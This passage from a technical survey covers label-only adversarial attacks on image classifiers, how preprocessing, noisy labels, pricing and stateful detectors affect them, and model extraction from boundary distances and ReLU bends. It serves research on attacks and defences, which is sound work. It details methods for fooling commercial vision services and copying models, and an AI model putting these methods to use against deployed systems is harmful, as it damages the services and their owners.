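GuidedRay, the September 2026 attack by Yuan and colleagues, tests many candidate starting rays, with one query each, to find one that reaches the target class. To make each candidate, it alters an image of the target class by rotating, cropping or recolouring it or adding noise. It keeps only the signs of the altered image's differences from x0 and queries one point along the resulting direction, at the same l2 distance from x0 as the altered image.

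GuidedRay keeps a ray only if the label is the target class, so it drops some rays that might have reached that class at another distance. Once a ray passes, the attack improves it with RayS's block flips.

The table shows success rates with one target-class image, within an l-infinity distance of 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on ImageNet. Bounce is another recent attack based on geometry.

| Dataset | Attack | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
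|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | GuidedRay | 14.4% | 31.3% | 81.0% |
| | Bounce | 3.7% | 10.8% | 69.5% |
| | HopSkipJumpAttack | 3.5% | 8.7% | 51.8% |
| | RayS | 5.2% | 14.1% | 38.9% |
| ImageNet | GuidedRay | 17.1% | 24.6% | 40.2% |
| | Bounce | 12.8% | 15.6% | 29.0% |
| | HopSkipJumpAttack | 15.0% | 18.3% | 35.5% |
| | RayS | 0% | 0% | 0% |

RayS starts without any information about the target class and never succeeded on ImageNet. GuidedRay led at every query budget, but the ImageNet limit is very loose, since it lets every value change by up to 51 of the 255 brightness levels. More images of the target class helped GuidedRay a lot. With 30, its success rate on ImageNet after 5,000 queries rose to 77.4%.

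Reza and colleagues had already found that extra target-class images give a better starting point for few extra queries. They tested a point on the ray towards each of 50 such images, at the best distance found so far, and ran a binary search only when the classifier labelled that point as the target class. This took about 110 more queries than using a single image and reduced the starting l2 distance from about 85 to below 55.

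## What real services add to the query count

Most of the experiments so far feed exact numbers into a network that always gives the same answer to the same input. A deployed service may round the pixel values, resize the image, answer partly at random or refuse to answer, and it usually charges for each query. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) found that a single processing step in front of a classifier could make label-only attacks up to seven times less effective.

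### Rounding

Ordinary image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the smallest change is 1/255, or about 0.004. HopSkipJumpAttack sets a probe's length to the distance divided by d, so at a distance of 10 on ImageNet, a probe changes each value by about 0.00000017, or 1/23,000 of a level. If the current image consists of whole levels, every probe rounds back to that image, and all 100 queries return the same label.

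An attack that stores its current image as exact numbers does only slightly better. A few values happen to lie so close to the border between two levels that a tiny probe moves them across it. Each probe changes the levels of about five of the 150,528 values, always from the same few dozen, so the labels contain no information about the rest.

Rounding affects longer probes less. A probe needs an l2 length of about 1.5 to change a typical value by one level. But curvature makes longer probes return the wrong sign more often, and in the bound from Chen and colleagues, the possible loss of cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients grows with the square of the probe's length. Rounding also becomes a bigger problem as the attack gets closer to x0. In HopSkipJumpAttack's own ImageNet tests, the median distance from x0 after 20,000 queries was 0.84, so a probe of length 1.5 would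 be longer than the remaining distance.

An attack can still use longer probes, within limits. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) used probes about 220 times the standard length on MNIST and 1,700 times on CIFAR-10, with a correspondingly coarser binary search. On classifiers without noise, the final distances did not get significantly worse.

Sitawarin and colleagues measured the effect of rounding on a ResNet-18 network, using 1,000 ImageNet images and 5,000 queries per image. HopSkipJumpAttack's mean untargeted distance was 3.6 without rounding and 29.1 with it. They reduced the latter to 5.0 by tuning γ, which controls the length of the probes in Foolbox, the software library they used. Values of γ far above the default almost always worked better.

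In QEBA, Li and colleagues also corrected the estimate itself. The attacker rounds each probe before sending it, then uses the rounded change instead of the planned one in the signed sum, so that each label is matched with the direction actually tested.

### Resizing, cropping and compression

Nearly all image classifiers take square images of a fixed size, so a service usually crops or resizes what it receives. Cropping an image from 256 by 256 pixels to 224 by 224 discards 23% of the pixels. Changes to those pixels never affect the label, but an attacker who doesn't know about the cropping still adds noise to them, which counts towards the distance.

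Resizing can discard much more. The nearest-neighbour method reduces an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 224 by 224 by keeping about one pixel in 21. The boundary normal then lies only in the kept pixels, but the attack draws its directions from all 3.1 million dimensions of the original image instead of 150,528. According to the cosine formula, reaching a given accuracy takes 21 times as many labels, and with a fixed number of labels the cosine falls by a factor of 4.6. HopSkipJumpAttack's distance rose by almost the same factor, from 3.6 to 16.5.

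The table gives mean l2 distances after 5,000 queries, using the best settings that Sitawarin and colleagues found. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and bilinear resizing averages neighbouring pixels. An "aware" attack accounts for the processing step.

| Processing step | Untargeted, unaware | Untargeted, aware | Targeted, unaware | Targeted, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | | 32.2 | |
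| Rounding to 256 levels | 5.0 | 3.9 | 45.6 | 33.9 |
| Cropping, 256 to 224 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 38.2 | 32.9 |
| Resizing, 1,024 to 224, nearest | 16.5 | 3.7 | 153.4 | 33.3 |
| Resizing, 1,024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 | 188.4 | 50.3 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 | 63.2 | 25.1 |

Extra queries don't make up for ignoring the processing step. Sitawarin and colleagues ran targeted QEBA with budgets from 500 to 50,000 queries, and its distance stopped falling after about 10,000. The version that ignored the processing step never got as close as the version that accounted for it, so multiplying a laboratory query count by a fixed number can't correct for the step.

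Finding out how the service processes an image takes far fewer queries. The attacker guesses a processing step, constructs pairs of images that this step would make identical, and checks whether the service gives both the same label. On public models hosted by Hugging Face, this took about 50 queries for common image sizes and 632 on average for any size from 200 to 800 pixels. Identifying cropping took 52 queries, and identifying JPEG compression took 70. An attacker needs to do this only once per service, regardless of how many images they attack, but the method works only if the real processing step is among the guesses.

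The aware attack got closer with JPEG compression than without processing, so compression is a poor defence against an attacker who knows about it. Processing also doesn't reliably neutralise finished adversarial images. In *VisualJevBench* (2026), which tests models that return scores as well as decisions, preprocessing stopped between 18% and 28% of the attacks that had succeeded without it.

### Noisy labels

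A service may also give different answers to the same query, for example because it spreads queries over several models or adds randomness as a defence. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested five kinds of noise:

- replacing a fixed share of labels with random other labels
- drawing each label at random according to the model's probabilities
- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network for each query
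- adding random noise to the input
- cropping and resizing the input at random

As with region-based classification, a single misleading label can ruin a binary search. On MNIST, HopSkipJumpAttack's search takes 15 labels. If each has a 5% chance of misleading the attack, more than half of all searches contain at least one error.

Gradient estimates suffer less, because errors partly cancel in a sum. If each sign is wrong with probability ε, the useful part of the average shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε. The number of labels needed for a cosine c is then

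q ≈ (π/2) d c² / ((1 − c²)(1 − 2ε)²)

This is the earlier formula for independent directions divided by (1 − 2ε)². A 5% error rate increases the number of labels by 23% and a 10% rate increases it by 56%, but a 45% rate multiplies it by 100.

PopSkipJump, which Simon-Gabriel and colleagues built from HopSkipJumpAttack, replaces the binary search with a statistical one. The search keeps a probability for each possible position of the boundary and estimates how sharp the boundary is and how often labels are wrong. Each query goes to the point where the label should be most informative. The search stops when further queries would use more labels than they save in the next gradient estimate. The attack then calculates how many labels it needs to match the cosine that HopSkipJumpAttack would reach without noise.

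The table shows median distances on 500 MNIST images when some labels are replaced at random. Distances are multiples of HopSkipJumpAttack's distance without noise.

| Labels replaced | HopSkipJumpAttack | HopSkipJumpAttack, majority of three | PopSkipJump | Queries for PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 14,270 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 17,856 |
| 10% | 6.0 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 17,931 |

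Sending every query three times and taking the majority label used about 40,000 queries and still worked less well. PopSkipJump needed only about a quarter more queries than it did without noise. At 10% noise, this increase is smaller than the formula predicts, perhaps because randomly replacing a wrong label usually gives another wrong label, which makes no difference to an untargeted attack.

Noise that blurs the boundary adds more queries. When a service draws labels according to the model's probabilities, an image on the boundary gets each label about half the time, and a short probe barely changes those odds. Within the blurred zone, halving the length of the probes quadruples the number of labels needed. HopSkipJumpAttack's tiny probes therefore work poorly here, and with repeated queries, it needed several orders of magnitude more queries than PopSkipJump. Using longer probes closed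 much of that gap.

At high noise levels, even PopSkipJump may need a million queries for one image. It still found adversarial examples about as close to the original image as those for the same network without noise, so the randomness increased the number of queries without making the network more robust.

### Early tests on commercial services

Published tests on commercial services are mostly old and small. They include the Clarifai tests by Brendel and colleagues and a successful attack on Google Cloud Vision by Ilyas and colleagues. The survey *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (2022) describes the Google Cloud Vision attack.

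In 2020, Li and colleagues tried QEBA on two services, with one pair of images for each. Face++, from the Chinese company MEGVII, compared two photographs and returned a confidence score for whether they showed the same person. The researchers used only whether the score was above 50%, because someone logging in to an app by face would see only the decision. They moved a photograph of a man towards one of a woman, with Face++ still matching the result to the man. On Microsoft Azure, they moved a picture of a cat towards the same woman's photograph, with the service still reporting no face.

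HopSkipJumpAttack made little progress on Face++. After more than 6,000 queries, its image still showed two pairs of eyes. Its image for Azure had the outlines of cat ears behind the woman's head. QEBA, which searches a smaller space, produced closer and smoother images on both services. Because each test used a single pair of images, the results show that such an attack was possible but not how often it would succeed.

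### Prices and rate limits

In 2019, Chen and colleagues reported that Google's vision service allowed at most 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, 10,000 queries would take less than six minutes, while the 1.2 million that the Boundary Attack needed to converge for an ImageNet image would take about 11 hours.

The bill is proportional to the number of queries. At an illustrative price of $1 per thousand, 10,000 queries would cost $10 and 1.2 million would cost $1,200. A limit and price like these would hardly hinder a modern attack on one image, but attacking 1,000 images with 10,000 queries each would take almost four days and cost $10,000.

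### Detecting an attack in progress

Gradient estimation requires hundreds of nearly identical images, which ordinary users rarely send. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* was an early proposal to keep a history of queries and look for groups of similar images. Later detectors, including BlackLight and PIHA, compare each new query with the stored ones and flag it if any are too similar.

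Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, look at whole groups of related queries instead. Their detector works as follows:

1. Reduce each image to a set of short codes that describe its textures. The similarity of two images is the share of codes they have in common.
2. Link each new query to the most similar earlier one, unless the similarity is no higher than is common between unrelated images.
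3. Add up the similarities of all the links in each connected group. An attack creates a large group with a high total, while most ordinary queries have few links or none.
4. Pick out groups with unusually high totals. A small neural network then checks whether their pattern of links resembles an attack.

The detector was tested on streams in which 1% of the queries came from attacks, using six attacks and four sets of images. On average it caught 96% of the attack queries, and 98% of the queries it flagged were attacks. It wrongly flagged 0.04% of ordinary queries. BlackLight caught 71% of attack queries and PIHA 77%.

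The results for the four label-only attacks on ImageNet show how early detection comes:

| Attack | Queries for a successful attack | Queries before detection | Attack queries caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 6,468 | 18.6 | 99% |
| SurFree, untargeted | 645 | 18.4 | 99% |
| HopSkipJumpAttack, targeted | 13,237 | 17.7 | 98% |
| QEBA, targeted | 15,425 | 18.8 | 97% |

BlackLight and PIHA caught only about 5% of SurFree's queries on ImageNet. The new detector did less well on CIFAR-10, where it caught 76% of QEBA's queries and 81% of SurFree's.

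False alarms could be a bigger problem on a real service than in these tests. If only one query in 10,000 came from an attack and the error rates stayed the same, a million queries would produce about 96 correct flags and 400 false ones. Innocent images that resemble each other also cause false alarms. When Li, Zhang and colleagues sent video frames of faces as separate queries, their detector flagged 0.23% of them, compared with 32% for BlackLight and 24% for PIHA.

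A detector that needs about 20 queries also can't stop an attack that finishes sooner. The attack in *VisualJevBench*, which had access to scores, needed 7.2 queries per image on average. Attackers who adapt to the defence have weakened some detectors of this kind, although the one from Li, Zhang and colleagues held up much better than the two earlier ones in their tests.

### Why flagged queries can matter more than the total

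The detection system returns no label for a flagged query. HopSkipJumpAttack's first binary search on an ImageNet image takes 26 labels, so detection after about 18 queries would usually stop the attack before it estimated its first gradient.

A service might instead close the account that sent the flagged query. Suppose an ordinary query costs a tenth of a cent and replacing a closed account costs $10. An attack with 10,000 queries and five flags would cost $60, while one with 1,000 queries and 200 flags would cost $2,001. Counting only queries would make the second attack look ten times more efficient.

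A filter for banned images can flag a query because of the label it returns. If the original image x0 is banned, every query that returns its label looks like an attempt to upload banned material. About a sixth to a half of HopSkipJumpAttack's probes return that label, depending on how far its binary search overshoots the boundary, so roughly 4,000 to 12,000 queries in a run of 25,000 would look like such attempts.

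## Using boundary distances to copy a model

Boundary distances are also useful for copying a model. Knowledge distillation trains a small network, the student, to match the probabilities that a larger network, the teacher, gives to each class. These probabilities contain more information than the label, for example that a handwritten 8 looks more like a 9 than a 1.

*Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation from a Decision-Based Black-Box Model* (Wang, 2021) adapts distillation to teachers that return only labels. If an image lies close to the boundary with another class, the teacher probably gives that class a fairly high probability. Distances to the boundaries can therefore stand in for the missing probabilities.

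### From distances to probabilities

For an image x0 with label m, the method needs a distance r_n to every other class n. Wang tries three measures:

- The sample distance is the l2 distance from x0 to the nearest of up to 100 images of class n. It takes no queries.
- The boundary distance uses the lines from x0 to the same images. A binary search on each line finds where the teacher's label changes to n, and the shortest result counts.
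- The minimal boundary distance starts from those boundary points and moves them closer to x0. Each step works much like one of HopSkipJumpAttack's, with 200 labels per estimate.

Let R be the sum of 1/r_n over all the other classes. The scores are then

score of class n = 1 / (r_n R²), score of class m = 1/R

To turn scores into probabilities, Wang divides them by 0.3, takes the exponential of each and scales the results to add up to 1. Suppose there are three classes, and an image of the first is at distance 1 from the second and 3 from the third. The probabilities are 59%, 32% and 9%. Doubling both distances changes the probabilities to 76%, 22% and 2%, so an image far from every boundary gets a more confident label.

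### What the student gains

Wang reports needing around 100 queries to estimate the boundary distance and 1,000 to 20,000 to estimate the minimal boundary distance. The table gives the accuracy of students trained with each measure. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and Flowers102 contains photographs of 102 kinds of flower. On the first three datasets, the student has half as many filters in each layer as the teacher.

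| Training method | Queries | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Flowers102 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student with correct labels only | none | 99.11% | 90.21% | 77.28% | 92.18% |
| Sample distance | none | 99.15% | 90.86% | 77.66% | 93.18% |
| Boundary distance | about 100 | 99.51% | 90.68% | 77.92% | 93.30% |
| Minimal boundary distance | 1,000–20,000 | 99.52% | 91.45% | 78.30% | 93.77% |
| Distillation with the real probabilities | one per image | 99.33% | 90.82% | 77.81% | 94.05% |

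The minimal boundary distance did better than the real probabilities on every dataset except Flowers102. Wang suggests that distances may sometimes contain more information than probabilities. But the differences are small, and Wang reported the best test accuracy from several query counts, which slightly favours this method. On MNIST, the gain over the ordinary boundary distance is one test image in 10,000.

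Students improved only slightly as the number of queries rose from 1,000 to 20,000. More queries made the distances shorter, but their ratios across classes stayed about the same. If every distance is 10% too long, every score is 10% too high, and the classes keep their order. Extra queries are more useful to someone looking for an adversarial example, who wants the shortest distance itself.

### From one image to a dataset

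CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and each needs a distance to nine other classes, which makes 450,000 distances. The table is based on this total and uses the same illustrative price and rate limit as the previous section.

| Queries per distance | One image | Whole dataset | Price | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 45 million | $45,000 | 17 days |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 450 million | $450,000 | 174 days |
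| 20,000 | 180,000 | 9 billion | $9 million | 9.5 years |

At 1,000 queries per distance, one image costs $9, about as much as a modern attack on a single image. The whole dataset costs 50,000 times as much. ImageNet would take over a trillion queries, because it has about 1.28 million training images and 999 other classes for each one.

Wang doesn't make clear whether the query counts are for one class or for all the classes of an image. Zhang, Chen and Lyu (2022), in *IDEAL*, put the number of queries at about 1,000 per MNIST image. If the counts cover all the classes, the totals for CIFAR-10 are a ninth as large, but at 1,000 queries per image the total is still 50 million.

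The more exact distance is hard to justify at these prices. On CIFAR-10, the sample distance improved the student by 0.38 percentage points without any queries. The boundary distance added another 0.26 points for $45,000, and the minimal boundary distance added another 0.38 points for at least $405,000 more.

### Copying without the training images

Wang also trains students without any of the teacher's training images. The method starts from random noise, finds the closest point on the boundary, estimates the normal there, and moves the noise away from the boundary. After many steps on MNIST, the noise begins to look like digits.

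This multiplies the number of queries again. Wang made 8,000 images per class, with 40 steps per image on MNIST, 100 on CIFAR-10, and up to 5,000 queries for each distance search. If every search used all 5,000, MNIST would take 16 billion queries and CIFAR-10 would take 40 billion. The student reached 96.5% accuracy on MNIST but only 59.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 77.3% for a student trained normally on real images.

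With a limited query budget, the method mostly fails. When Zhang and colleagues allowed 250,000 queries on CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell to 32%. At 1,000 queries per soft label, that budget covers only 250 images. Their own method, IDEAL, trains an image generator using the student's gradients, which can be computed without querying the teacher. It then queries the teacher once per finished image to get a label. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) also reports much better results than Wang's on CIFAR-10 from labels alone.

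Some more recent copying attacks use far smaller budgets. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) groups attacks by total queries, including groups for budgets under 2,500, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000. At 1,000 queries per image, 40,000 queries would give soft labels for only 40 images.

Using each label to estimate several distances also saves queries. *Smoothing the Black-Box* (Jiménez and Pujol, 2026) copies two-class models by training the copy to predict the distance to the boundary, with a plus or minus sign to show the class. To use fewer queries, one of its methods labels a small cloud of points and a larger cloud around the same centre. It then estimates each small-cloud point's distance to the boundary as the distance to the nearest point in the larger cloud that has a different label.

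Measuring distances for 100,000 points by searching around each one separately, with five rounds of 1,000 queries per point, takes 500 million queries. Using 1,000 clusters, each with 100 inner and 1,000 outer points, takes 1.1 million. Copies trained on these distances were generally more faithful than copies trained on plain labels when the number of points was small or moderate, but the datasets had at most 60 dimensions. Random clouds of points are much less useful for images, because the best of 1,000 random directions from a CIFAR-10 image typically has a cosine of only about 0.06 with the boundary normal. On a flat boundary, the measured distance would be about 17 times too long.

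### Recovering weights from bends in the boundary

A distilled student imitates the teacher's answers but has its own weights. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) try to recover the teacher's actual weights when the teacher is a network of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise.

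As long as no neuron switches on or off, the whole network is a linear function of its input, so the decision boundary is exactly flat. The boundary bends only where a neuron switches. Take a neuron in the first layer with weights w. If the margin's gradient is a on the side where the neuron is off, it is a + bw on the other side, for some number b. The attack finds w as follows:

1. Find a boundary point by binary search. Move in a straight line along the flat piece until the boundary turns away, which marks a bend.
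2. Measure the boundary normal on each side of the bend. Labels give only the directions of a and a + bw, but w must lie in the plane that contains both.
3. Repeat this at another bend caused by the same neuron. The two planes share a single line, and w lies along it.

For example, suppose a network has three inputs. At one bend, the normals point along (1, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2), and at another they point along (0, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 2). The planes spanned by these two pairs share only the direction (1, 2, 2), so the neuron's weights are a multiple of it. With many inputs, planes from different neurons almost never share a line, so the attacker can use this test to work out which bends come from the same neuron.

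The size of the multiple doesn't matter, because the next layer's weights can compensate for it. Its sign matters because it determines on which side of its boundary the neuron is active. An earlier method tried every combination of signs, which would mean 2^256 combinations for a layer of 256 neurons.

Carlini and colleagues instead follow the boundary away from the bend in both directions until a neuron in a later layer causes another bend. The next bend usually comes sooner on the side where the first neuron is on, because that neuron's output also changes there. A single comparison of the two sides is often wrong, so they take a majority vote over 100 to 1,000 bends. Once they know a whole layer, they can compute its output for any input and use much the same method on the next layer.

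### Why flat pieces allow precision

To measure a normal n, the attack takes a small step α along one axis, then uses binary search along another axis to find the distance β that leads back to the boundary. Where the boundary is flat, α and β give the exact ratio of the two coordinates of n. Repeating this for the other axes gives the whole normal, and each extra label in a search halves that coordinate's error.

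For an MNIST image, reducing the angle between the estimate and n to 0.00001 radians takes roughly 20,000 labels this way. Summing signed random directions would take about 12 trillion. On a curved boundary, the step α would introduce an error that a longer binary search can't remove.

An adversarial attack makes progress with a cosine of 0.02, but recovering weights requires nearly perfect normals. If the normals are wrong, the planes no longer share the line that contains w, and small errors in one layer affect all the later ones. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) also points out that noise can look like a bend. Both attacks assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture and can send any real numbers as input, to high precision. Rounding the inputs would erase most of the small steps.

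### Networks extracted so far

Carlini and colleagues tested their method on a CIFAR-10 network with 935,370 parameters and 832 hidden neurons. They recovered most weights to at least 18 binary digits. Recovering the early layers took a few thousand bends, while later layers could take millions because some neurons are almost always off.

This test covered only part of a label-only attack. It used normals computed from the network's own weights, skipped the step of sorting bends by neuron, and assumed exact knowledge of all earlier layers. A later version of the paper includes a complete attack, but on an artificial 32-input network whose weights were chosen to make the signs easier to find.

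Ito and colleagues extracted trained networks using only labels, but the networks were much smaller. The table shows their results on MNIST for networks with 16 neurons in each hidden layer.

| Hidden layers | Parameters | Bends collected | Queries | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13,546 | 20,000 | 5.3 billion | 98.5% |
| 6 | 14,090 | 400,000 | 106 billion | 99.9% |

The extraction recovered every neuron except those that were off for at least 99% of random inputs. The copies' agreement with the original networks was measured on random noise, so it might be higher or lower on real digits. At $1 per thousand queries, extracting the smaller network would cost $5.3 million.

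Collecting bends took more than 99.8% of the queries, about 265,000 labels per bend. If the labels needed per bend grow in proportion to the number of input coordinates, collecting a million bends from the larger CIFAR-10 network would take about a trillion labels.

Finding the signs took no extra queries. Where a neuron is on, the normal includes an extra multiple of w, so the cosine between the normal and w varies more from bend to bend than where the neuron is off. Ito and colleagues compare this variation on the two sides of the bends, after correcting for directions that many neurons share. With exact normals and 50 bends per neuron, they found 506 of 510 signs in a wider MNIST network, while the voting method found 337. *Normal Alignment* (2026) also uses the normals to find signs without trying every combination.

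*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) extends black-box tests to LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, but its tests on networks with 3,072 inputs are only partly black-box.

Neurons that stay on for every input the attacker tries are a further obstacle because the attacker sees no bends from them. Ito, Miura and Todo had already shown in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) that even one such neuron can stop the attack unless the attacker recovers its weights another way. Some of these neurons do switch off for rare inputs, but finding such an input becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper.
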